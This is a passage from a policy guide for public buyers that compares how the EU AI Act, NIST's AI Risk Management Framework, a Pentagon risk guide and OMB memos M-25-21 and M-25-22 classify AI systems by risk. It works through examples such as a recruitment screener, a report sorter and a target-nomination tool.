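| Recruitment | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | Scheduling interviews |
| Public benefits | Evaluating eligibility for essential benefits, granting or denying them | Pointing a case officer to the relevant law |
| Policing | Lie detection, judging the reliability of evidence, profiling suspects, assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim | Predicting where burglaries will happen, with no link to individuals |
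| Migration | Lie detection, assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter, helping to examine visa and asylum applications, identifying people | Converting visa documents to text and filing them in fixed folders |

With a fixed list, buyers don't have to argue about how much harm each system could do, but the list also omits some systems that could do harm. For example, a burglary forecast that doesn't identify individuals can still lead police to patrol the same streets every night, and residents have no say in it.

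A use stays on the list even when it is outsourced. If a police force hires a contractor to profile suspects, the contractor's system is treated as if the police were using it themselves.

The class depends on the system's *intended purpose*, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft, a system counts as high-risk if the sales pitch promotes high-risk uses, even when the terms of service forbid them. The same applies to a general-purpose tool whose documents present it as suitable for nearly any use and do not consistently rule out high-risk ones. A buyer should therefore keep the brochure and the demonstration slides, which could matter as much as the contract in a later dispute.

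### Exemptions under Article 6(3)

The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the rule, exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. Systems that are high-risk because of product safety law cannot use this exemption.

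**A narrow procedural task** can be changing the format of data, sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates. Sorting school applications by the year group applied for would qualify, and so would returning incomplete forms to applicants. Under the European Commission's draft, a task is no longer narrow once it involves value judgements, such as scoring or ranking material or labelling some of it "less useful". This limit is strict but sensible, for the same reason that the order of the report sorter's list matters.

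**Improving completed human work.** A person must have finished the task before the system refines the result. The system might point out a contradiction in a written decision or link the conclusions to the evidence. If it proposes a substantially different outcome, it has replaced the work. The improvement also must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of anyone the decision affects.

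**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A benefits office could use AI to find officials whose decisions depart from those in similar earlier cases. The tool may do this only after an official has completed the assessment, and it must not propose outcomes for live cases. This condition allows AI a larger role than the others do, because the comparison can lead someone to change a decision. But a person must first review the case properly, looking at both the original evidence and the tool's flag.

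Indexing, searching and linking records before an assessment begins can qualify as a preparatory task. The output has to be general background, such as the legal provisions that apply to a type of claim. A recommendation about a particular claimant is too close to the decision to qualify.

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people always stays high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. *Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health, work performance or likely behaviour. Simply grouping people by age or height may not be profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. The draft also gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. The tool meets the condition on past decisions but stays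 high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

Vendors cannot avoid the rule by splitting a product into modules. If one module extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third ranks the results, the draft treats them as one system when together they influence the hiring decision. Adding a person to approve each output does not, on its own, exempt the product either. Human involvement counts towards the exemption only where it helps show that the machine's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement on finished work.

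The law firm Osborne Clarke warned, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Even so, it is an imperfect guide to how serious a system's effects could be. Under the draft, a provider that meets a condition for exemption doesn't have to assess separately how much harm the system could do, and the system may be exempt even though some risk remains. A duplicate detector in an asylum office could qualify as procedural, yet if it wrongly merged the files of two people with similar names, one of them might lose a claim. A buyer concerned about that outcome has to test for it without help from the Act.

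### Who decides the class

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption, and must document that assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. Under the European Commission's draft, the document should describe the system's purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database.

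The Omnibus shortened the database entry by removing the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The entry still identifies the condition the provider relies on, so a buyer can see that a vendor calls its tool "preparatory" but has to ask the vendor why. National authorities can demand the full assessment, but Article 6 gives buyers no such right, so they should make receiving it a condition of the purchase.

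An exemption removes the buyer's high-risk duties as well as the vendor's, so a ministry that accepts a wrong claim of exemption may skip required safeguards. The vendor has an interest in making that claim.

Each country has market surveillance authorities, regulators that can check whether products on sale comply with EU law. Under Article 80, they can evaluate a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and order corrective action. They can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If an AI company sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise the company, while national authorities would supervise a ministry that used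 the tool.

These checks come after the provider's decision, and often after the sale. No regulator has to approve an exemption before a public body relies on it.

Regulators will probably start from the European Commission's guidelines. The Act required them by February 2, 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on May 19. Consultation ran until July 23, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. In September the Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to a draft. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. A buyer who departs from them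 should record the reasons.

### What vendors and public buyers must do

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must:

- manage its risks throughout its life
- use training and test data of suitable quality, and check them for bias
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for use
- build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
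- assess whether the system meets these requirements, declare that it does, and register it

After the sale, the provider has to monitor performance and report serious incidents.

Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Biometric systems require an outside assessor, though some providers can avoid this by following approved standards. The vendor of a high-risk system must therefore produce evidence of compliance, but a buyer may still want someone else to check it.

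A public body that uses the system has its own duties. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, make sure the data it feeds in are relevant, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it sees a serious risk, it must stop using the system and report the problem. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, with some exceptions for the police. An employer must tell its workers before it uses such a system on them.

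Public bodies also register their own use of most listed systems, and must not use a system that its provider has not registered. Police and migration uses go into a non-public part of the database.

A public body must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before it first uses the system. The assessment describes where the system fits into the body's work, how long and how often it will run, whom it will affect and what harm they could suffer. It also covers who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, the body can cross-refer to any data protection assessment it has already written, and the AI Office is to supply a questionnaire.

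Of all the Act's documents, this document comes closest to assessing the consequences of a system's use, because the buyer writes it about its own use. A vendor may know how often its benefits tool makes mistakes, but only the benefits office knows whether it stops payments at once or waits for an appeal. However, the Act does not set a level of harm at which the office must give up the purchase.

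### When a buyer takes on a provider's duties

Under Article 25, a buyer can become the provider of a system that someone else built. According to the European Commission's draft, this happens if the buyer:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that then remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

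The change of purpose is the easiest to make by accident. Suppose an immigration office buys a general-purpose writing assistant for drafting letters, and a manager then sets it up to read asylum applications and suggest which ones look weak. The model hasn't changed, but the office now has a high-risk system and probably all the duties of the company that sells one, including having technical documentation for a model it did not train.

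The European Union has made the original vendor's obligations in this situation more specific. The vendor must disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, give access for testing, and hand over enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance. A vendor that doesn't can be fined. But the vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

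A sentence like that in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the immigration office with a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them. The office should check for such a sentence before signing. If officials might later want to use the tool for casework, they can negotiate the vendor's help in advance, using the EU's model contract clauses for AI as a starting point.

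### Military, defence and national security uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of organisation involved. A private contractor's system can therefore be exempt, and the Act can cover a defence ministry's system if it serves a civilian purpose.

The Act's military exemption applies only to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A recital, part of the introductory text that explains the Act's rules, addresses systems that move between military and civilian use. If an army lends its video-analysis software to the police to search for a suspect, even temporarily, that use falls within the Act, and the police must ensure that the system complies. The Act also covers systems sold for both military and civilian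 purposes, and their providers must meet its rules. An army can, however, use a civilian product for defence without bringing that use under the Act.

The European Commission's draft applies the same reasoning to intelligence services. If a provider sells a system for a listed policing use to both the police and an intelligence agency, the system is high-risk. The provider and the police have duties, but the agency has none as a user. The Act doesn't apply if only intelligence agencies use the system and they act entirely outside law enforcement. Some agencies also investigate crimes, and the Act covers that part of their work.

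### The screener, the sorter and the target-nomination tool

Suppose that the buyer is now a European defence ministry.

| Purchase as set up | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Recruitment screener also sold to private employers | High-risk |
| Recruitment screener built only to select soldiers | Unclear, possibly excluded |
| Report sorter used only by military intelligence | Excluded |
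| Sorter shared with police, ordering reports by subject and date | Covered, probably not high-risk |
| Sorter shared with police, ranking reports by how suspicious the people in them seem | High-risk |
| Target-nomination tool used only by the armed forces | Excluded |

The recruitment screener evaluates candidates, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. A recruiting officer can overrule it, but the European Commission's draft treats a tool as high-risk if its scores or shortlists appreciably influence the choice. The screener also judges each applicant's suitability from personal data, so it almost certainly profiles people, which rules out an exemption.

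The vendor of an off-the-shelf screener must therefore meet the high-risk rules. It is less certain that the ministry must meet a user's duties. If the ministry screens civilian accountants and cooks, the purpose is hard to describe as exclusively military. If it selects only infantry, a lawyer could argue that raising an army is a military purpose. An applicant rejected by mistake suffers the same harm in both cases, so the ministry has a good reason to apply the high-risk duties without waiting for a court to decide.

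Sharing the sorter with the police brings it within the Act, but it is high-risk only if it performs one of the listed policing tasks. The draft does not count searching, clustering or indexing documents as judging evidence, so a tool that only groups reports by subject should not be high-risk. The draft also gives the example of a police tool that estimates the terrorist threat to a district from intelligence reports, which is not high-risk because it does not evaluate individuals.

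A small change to how the sorter ranks reports can change its classification. If it moves a report up because the person named in it resembles past suspects, it is profiling that person, and if the police use it to detect or investigate crimes, it is high-risk with no exemption. If it ranks reports by how credible the informant is, and detectives use it in an open investigation, it is evaluating the reliability of evidence, which is also a listed use. The buyer has to find out what determines the ranking, and a vendor that cannot explain it has not shown that the sorter belongs in the lower class.

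The Act excludes the target-nomination tool as long as only the armed forces use it, and for military purposes. This exclusion reflects the limits of the EU's powers over national defence, not a judgement that the tool is safe, and other law, including the law of armed conflict, still applies. But the Act could require a program office to do a rights assessment for software that picks interview candidates and not for software that picks people to bomb. An office that used the Act as its only guide would therefore scrutinise the hiring software more than the targeting software, when it should do the reverse.

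### How often the class is unclear

In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, tried to classify 106 company AI systems under a draft of the Act. It classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, and could not decide on the other 40 per cent. The true high-risk share could therefore have been from 18 to 58 per cent.

Those figures are a poor guide to how many systems would be unclear today. The study covered business uses, so it offers little evidence about police forces or benefits offices, and it came before the final wording of the exemptions, the Commission's examples and the new definition of a safety component. Each of these should have settled some doubtful cases, though the exemptions may also have created new ones.

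The European Commission's draft still relies on fine distinctions and takes nearly 150 pages to cover the listed uses. In one example, a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but it would be high-risk if it chose the qualifications itself. The two versions could look identical on a vendor's website. The draft even mixes up two of its own conditions, describing a tool that organises CVs as performing a narrow procedural task but citing the clause on preparatory tasks.

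When a system's risk class is unclear, a buyer can ask the vendor in writing, then the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or the national regulator. Until the buyer gets a good answer, it is safer to plan for the high-risk duties, because dropping a test from a contract is easier than adding one.

### Dates and registration duties

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text sets fixed dates for the start of the high-risk duties, instead of linking it to the readiness of supporting measures as the Commission had proposed. A buyer can write those dates into a contract.

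| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties and the Act's remaining general rules |
| December 2, 2026 | The new prohibitions; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
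| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Act does not make clear whether vendors must register yet. The European Union postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duties are in Section 5 and, read literally, have applied since August 2, 2026. Section 1, which defines the high-risk class and its exemptions, does not apply until December 2027. It is hard to see how a vendor could have to register its exemption from a class that has no legal effect yet. A buyer who wants an entry to check before then should require one in the contract. For listed uses, the buyer's user duties, the rights assessment and Article 25 also do not apply until December 2027.

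A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment screener before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, provided that it does not significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on August 2, 2030. A ministry could therefore legally buy a screener in 2029 that has never been through the Act's checks. To find out whether a screener is exempt, the ministry would have to ask the vendor when it sold the first copy and what has changed since.

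## Applying US civilian rules and NIST's framework

Two US documents apply when an American office buys a spare-parts forecaster or a recruitment screener, purchases that Directive 3000.09 does not address and the EU AI Act does not normally cover. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and offers a method for thinking through the risks of any AI system. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, binds federal agencies and requires extra safeguards for uses classed as high-impact AI.

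### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

- **Govern** sets up the organisation's policies, responsibilities and training.
- **Map** establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect.
- **Measure** tests and tracks the risks that turn up in mapping.
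- **Manage** settles what to do about those risks, including whether to use the system at all.

Governing goes on all the time, while the other functions can apply to a particular system at particular points in its life.

Under Map, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, good or bad. It can draw on the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. Under Manage, it decides which risks to treat first, based on their impact, their likelihood and its available resources.

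For the target-nomination tool, a program office might record that the software could mistake a family home for a command post, that a similar tool had made such errors before, and that people would die if nobody caught one. The framework gives the office a place to record these risks, but no scale for rating them and no threshold above which the office must require more tests.

NIST left these out on purpose. It wrote the framework to be "use-case agnostic", for organisations of any size in any sector, and it leaves each one to set its own *risk tolerance*, or how much risk it will bear to achieve its aims. The closest it comes to setting a limit is advising organisations to safely stop developing or using a system if severe harm is already happening or a catastrophe is possible, until the risk can be managed. Leaving the limits to each organisation is reasonable, because a bank, a hospital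 and an air force might all use the framework, and any shared cut-off would be wrong for most of them. But a buyer can't learn much from a vendor's claim to follow the framework, because the vendor may have a careful process and still have accepted a risk that the buyer would refuse.

### Getting a tier from the framework

To turn the framework into tiers, a buyer has to define levels of severity for its own work, choose the cut-offs between tiers, set the minimum evidence for each tier and name the official who may accept the remaining risk. NIST calls a version of the framework adapted to one setting a *profile*. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026. These cover a technology and a group of industries, so a program office would still have to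 write its own profile for the decisions it supports.

A voluntary Pentagon guide, DoD's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*, shows what the additions might look like. It builds on NIST's framework and works as follows:

1. The assessors define which consequences count as extreme, major, modest or minor.
2. They list the system's risks under six headings: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability.
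3. They put each risk in one of four probability bands, from "very unlikely" (up to about 20 per cent) to "very likely" (above about 80 per cent), and read a score from a matrix.
4. They choose a response to each risk, such as mitigating or avoiding it, and score what remains.
5. They add up the remaining scores under each heading and compare them with thresholds that the decision maker has set.
6. If the system misses a threshold, they refer the decision to field it to someone more senior.

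In the guide's example, a likely risk with an extreme consequence scores 12, and falls to 4 once mitigation makes it very unlikely. The guide also suggests possible thresholds: every risk below 6, the total under each heading below 30, and zero risk of harm to people or the environment.

These sample thresholds would not work well for the most dangerous purchases. A tool with a 15 per cent chance of an extreme error would score 4, well below 6. It would fail the zero-harm condition if the error could hurt someone, but no targeting tool could meet that condition, so an office buying one would have to write different thresholds with little guidance on where to set them. The scores also combine probability with consequence, so a buyer should set the tier from the consequence levels alone and use the full score later, when there are test results to help judge whether the system is good enough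 to field.

The guide's treatment of linked systems is more useful. If one system influences another, assessors add a share of the first system's score to the second's. In an example with a 30 per cent influence, a social total of 7 adds 2.1 points. If the report sorter fed into the target-nomination tool, this rule would stop an office from assessing the sorter as if it only arranged an analyst's reading. The office would have to guess the percentage, but it would also have to notice the link.

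The Pentagon presents the guide as a prompt for discussion. The guide's questions are not pass-or-fail criteria, and a good score is not authorisation to field a system.

### The revision of the framework

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST says on its website that it is revising the document. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework. No revised version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is the one to use.

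The requested deletions would remove subjects from NIST's framework without changing its method, and none of them would add tiers or a risk tolerance. A buyer that cites the framework in a contract should specify version 1.0, so that a later revision doesn't change what the vendor has promised.

### High-impact AI

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), has governed AI in federal agencies since April 3, 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

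- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and classified information

The test is therefore based on how much the decision depends on the AI and how serious the decision's effects are, much like the medical software grid. But the grid has four categories and OMB has only two classes, so a tool that plays a modest part in a serious decision gets the same treatment as one that forecasts demand for office supplies.

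The memo does not explain what makes a basis "principal". The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so a tool could qualify even if an official also weighs other evidence. OMB adds that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. The memo also recognises that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision, but it adds no duties for such uses unless the output is also a principal basis for the decision.

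M-25-21 covers the military departments as well as civilian agencies, but not AI that is part of a *national security system*. Under US law, that term includes systems that handle classified information and systems involved in intelligence, the command of forces or weapons. It also includes systems critical to a military mission, except routine business software such as logistics and personnel management. So the memo should cover an unclassified spare-parts forecaster or recruitment screener, even at the Pentagon. The target-nomination tool, the interceptor and a report sorter that serves military intelligence would fall outside it. The White House ordered a separate policy for national security systems in June 2026. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the memo's high-impact requirements, though OMB encourages them to follow its safeguards.

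The forecaster would not usually be high-impact. It might be if it determined the stock of parts for a fleet of nuclear bombers, because the bombers are strategic assets.

### Presumed uses and how agencies rebut them

The memo lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Several concern physical danger, such as safety-critical functions of infrastructure, the movement of robots and vehicles, medical diagnosis, and the use of force. Others concern decisions about people:

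- **Policing:** assessing the risk that individuals pose, identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media
- **Migration:** assessing foreign nationals who want to enter or stay
- **Benefits:** deciding who qualifies, detecting fraud, setting penalties
- **Federal employment:** screening before hiring, pay, promotion, discipline, dismissal

The policing category is broader than its EU counterpart in at least one respect, because it covers even crime forecasts that are not linked to individuals. The list is not exhaustive, so an unlisted use can still meet the definition.

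To rebut the presumption, an agency official writes down why a use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time and must give OMB the document on request. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision.

Read literally, the presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. Agencies can therefore concede that hiring has serious effects but argue that the software was not a principal basis for the hiring decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) showed agencies how to make this argument in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which gives OPM's own view, developed in consultation with OMB.

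OPM concludes that a résumé screener is generally not high-impact if it finds and summarises the evidence on each applicant and an official then decides from the underlying documents. The official must be able to justify the decision from those documents and should reach the same result without the summary. If officials approve the tool's output without making their own decision, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

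If a screener scores or ranks people, an official must also be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If the AI is the only scoring instrument and nobody can check how it reached a score, OPM says the AI is probably a principal basis, even if a person certifies the result.

OPM also supplies model wording for the rebuttal, with a space for the facts of the workflow. The wording commits the agency to reconsider if the tool or process changes, or if an audit shows that the review is not working. Filling in this form before anyone has watched officials use the screener would be risky.

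FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports an objection from Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. He generally welcomed the clearer instructions but pointed out that a tool could assess candidates, summarise their applications and recommend some of them without having to meet the minimum safeguards. Such a tool would influence who gets hired. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, in effect addressed the opposite complaint, that "overly cautious" agencies had treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

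OPM's conditions answer part of the objection, because an official who works from the full record may well catch a bad summary, but doing so takes time. A recruiting officer who reads all 3,000 applications saves little by using the screener, while reading only the summaries makes the screener high-impact. Staff cuts make full review harder to sustain. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the judgment in its title to an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. An agency's rebuttal could be true when written but become false when the agency next loses reviewers.

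The same screener would almost certainly be high-risk under the EU Act because it profiles applicants. A vendor could truthfully tell a European buyer that its product is in the top class and an American buyer that, under OPM's reasoning, it is not.

### The minimum practices, pilots and waivers

An agency with a high-impact use must follow seven practices:

1. **Test the system before deployment.** If the agency cannot see the code, model or data, it can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.
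2. **Write an impact assessment.** It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, its data, its cost, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and when the agency will reassess it.
3. **Monitor the system in use**, including for changes in the data or the setting.
4. **Train and assess the operators.**
5. **Provide human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal**, where appropriate.
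7. **Take feedback** from users and the public, where appropriate.

If a vendor runs the test itself, the agency should withhold the correct answers, or it will have little more than the vendor's claims to rely on. The impact assessment has a better check, because someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the person who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. The reviewer cannot block the system, but the person who signed would find an unanswered warning awkward to explain after an accident.

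An agency that cannot meet the practices must safely stop using the AI, unless the use is an exempt pilot or has a waiver. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum size or length for pilots, so a buyer should write limits on both into the pilot agreement.

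The chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a specific system, but only after finding in writing that a practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and cannot delegate these duties.

OMB also gives chief AI officers the job of promoting AI adoption, so the person who grants a waiver may be the person who most wants the system running. An agency can reduce this conflict by involving someone else. At the General Services Administration, for example, waiver requests also go to a board of senior leaders, according to Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*

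### What changed from the 2024 memo

The Biden administration's memo, M-24-10, defined two classes of AI. In Langevin's summary, AI was *rights-impacting* if its output was a principal basis for decisions with legally significant effects on matters such as civil rights, privacy, housing or jobs. It was *safety-impacting* if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The 2025 memo merged the two classes into one, high-impact AI. Thomson Reuters (2025) notes that the new memo kept the exclusion for national security systems.

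With the merger, agencies no longer have to decide which kind of harm a system could do. But the 2024 memo gave agencies extra duties for rights-impacting systems. They had to look for discrimination and reduce it, notify people affected by decisions, and maintain ways to opt out. The 2025 memo replaced most of this with a record of possible effects on civil rights and a chance to appeal. An applicant rejected by the screener can't make much use of an appeal without knowing that software was involved.

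Langevin finds that the requirements for testing, training and human oversight are largely unchanged. The impact assessment now gives more space to benefits and costs. The chief AI officer or an advisory board used to carry out the independent review. Now anyone in the agency who is not involved in the project can do it, which is quicker but may mean a junior employee has to criticise a senior colleague's project.

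The 2025 memo also leaves each agency to design more of the procedure itself. Langevin warns that small agencies may struggle to do this, and gives the example of the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which was still developing its process for high-impact AI.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the affected systems. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their public lists of AI uses.

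| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its list showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
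| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Had stopped no uses; its list did not sort them by risk |
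| Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated list and did not respond |

Some of these agencies may have caught up since. Homeland Security had also been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But it was using AI in some of the most sensitive settings. Its Mobile Fortify app, for example, identifies people from photographs that agents take during law enforcement operations.

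Reclassification needs a closer look than the other outcomes because it removes the duty without any change to the software. Energy's decision may have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a serious decision, but outsiders would need the written reasons to judge. FedScoop found few waivers. In the one it described, Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that did not need a waiver, because Energy had classed it as not high-impact.

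Agencies had more than a year's warning. According to Biometric Update, many of the practices came from the 2024 memo, which set a deadline of December 1, 2024, and let agencies request extensions. The public cannot check the Pentagon's progress in the same way, because OMB does not require the Pentagon to list individual uses.

### What M-25-22 requires at each stage of a purchase

M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI. Its companion, M-25-22, governs how they buy it. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency has renewed or extended since then. It follows a purchase through six stages:

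1. **Requirements.** The agency assembles a team with the relevant expertise, which can include lawyers, privacy officials and security specialists, and lists the potential risks. It must identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and, as far as practicable, make an initial decision on whether any is high-impact.
2. **Market research and planning.** The agency should ask vendors for demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use, including on its own kind of network.
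3. **Solicitation.** The agency sets terms that make it easier to change vendors later. JD Supra lists portability, licensing and pricing among them.
4. **Selection and award.** The agency tests proposed products where it can. The contract covers data rights, privacy and monitoring, and for high-impact uses it has to support the minimum practices.
5. **Contract administration.** The agency monitors the system's performance and risks.
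6. **Closeout.** The agency secures the data it needs before the vendor leaves.

The most useful part for tiering is the initial decision, at the requirements stage, about whether a system will probably be high-impact. An agency that expects a screener to be high-impact can ask every bidder for test access while they are still competing. OMB also asks for "reasonably foreseeable" uses as well as the planned one, so an office buying a writing assistant should consider whether managers might later use it to assess people.

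The memo's footnote defining high-impact AI refers to output that serves as "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one, so a contracting officer who relied on the footnote could miss a tool that M-25-21 covers. The footnote defers to M-25-21, so the broader wording should prevail.

M-25-22 does not cover national security systems, intelligence agencies, or AI that a contractor uses only incidentally. It also excludes common commercial products that are widely available to the public and have substantial functions besides AI, such as a word processor with a built-in spelling checker. This exclusion might have applied to the building-maintenance software that the General Services Administration received with a chatbot it had not requested. That chatbot could still have become as consequential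 as one the agency had ordered.

Langevin recalls earlier research which found that agencies and vendors had trouble working out when in an acquisition to assess risks and impacts. AI guidance had been added to the ordinary purchasing rules. That criticism concerned the period of the 2024 memo, and M-25-22 only partly resolves it. M-25-22 puts the initial decision at the start of the acquisition, and M-25-21 requires the full impact assessment before deployment, so an agency could still sign the contract before assessing the system. Once the contract is signed, the vendor has less reason to hand over anything it left out. A buyer can avoid this by drafting the impact assessment before the solicitation, marking the questions that only a vendor can answer, and requiring bidders to answer them.

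### The four schemes compared

The columns below show the main rule in each scheme. For OMB, that is M-25-21.

| | Directive 3000.09 | EU AI Act | NIST framework | OMB memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is sorted** | Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions | AI systems, mainly by intended purpose | Nothing; it helps organise the risks of any AI system | Federal agencies' uses of AI |
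| **Who decides the tier** | The program office, which can ask a working group for advice | The provider, though regulators can correct it later | The organisation, if it chooses to create tiers | The agency; its chief AI officer can overrule a finding that a use is not high-impact |
| **What triggers the top tier** | An autonomous weapon with no exemption or earlier approval goes to senior review | A listed use, or a safety role in certain regulated products, makes a permitted system high-risk unless an exemption applies | No top tier | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as on rights or safety |
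| **Whether it binds** | Yes, within the Pentagon; the deputy secretary can waive senior review | Yes, by law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | No | Yes, for agencies; the chief AI officer can waive individual practices |
| **What it excludes** | Unarmed systems, cyber capabilities, mines, manually guided munitions and anything else that is not a covered weapon | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | No sector or use | National security systems and some research; intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules |

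## Scoring consequence when no rule sets the tier

None of the binding rules clearly covers the target-nomination tool if it runs on a headquarters server, and NIST's framework has no tiers to put it in. In a case like this, the program office has to score the consequence of a wrong decision and record its reasoning so someone else can check it.

A buyer can borrow from two published methods, though neither covers all five purchases. Military Standard 882E, the safety standard that Directive 3000.09 refers weapon designers to, scores software by the harm it could do and how much it controls. Canada's government uses a questionnaire to score automated decisions about people.

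### Writing down the decision

Before scoring anything, the program office should write down five facts about the decision that the software supports. For the intelligence report sorter, the record might look like this:

- **Action that follows:** An analyst reads the top 200 of the day's 600 reports, and other offices may act on what the analyst writes.
- **Who takes the decision:** The analyst chooses what to read. Nobody decides anything about the other 400 reports.
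- **Who bears an error:** People named in a misleading report near the top, and people whom a warning near the bottom would have protected.
- **When it becomes irreversible:** When a raid begins, or when the attack described in an unread warning takes place.
- **Decisions a year:** About 219,000 rankings.

The action is the easiest of these to get wrong. The office should ask what someone will do because of the software's output, then what happens after that, until it reaches something that affects a person or equipment. It should do this even when the software produces only a ranked list, which a vendor may say is harmless.

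The time available to reverse a decision varies widely. A supply officer can cancel a parts order until the supplier ships it, and a recruiting officer can call back a rejected applicant until the intake is full. A commander who has approved a missile strike may have only the missile's flight time to call it off.

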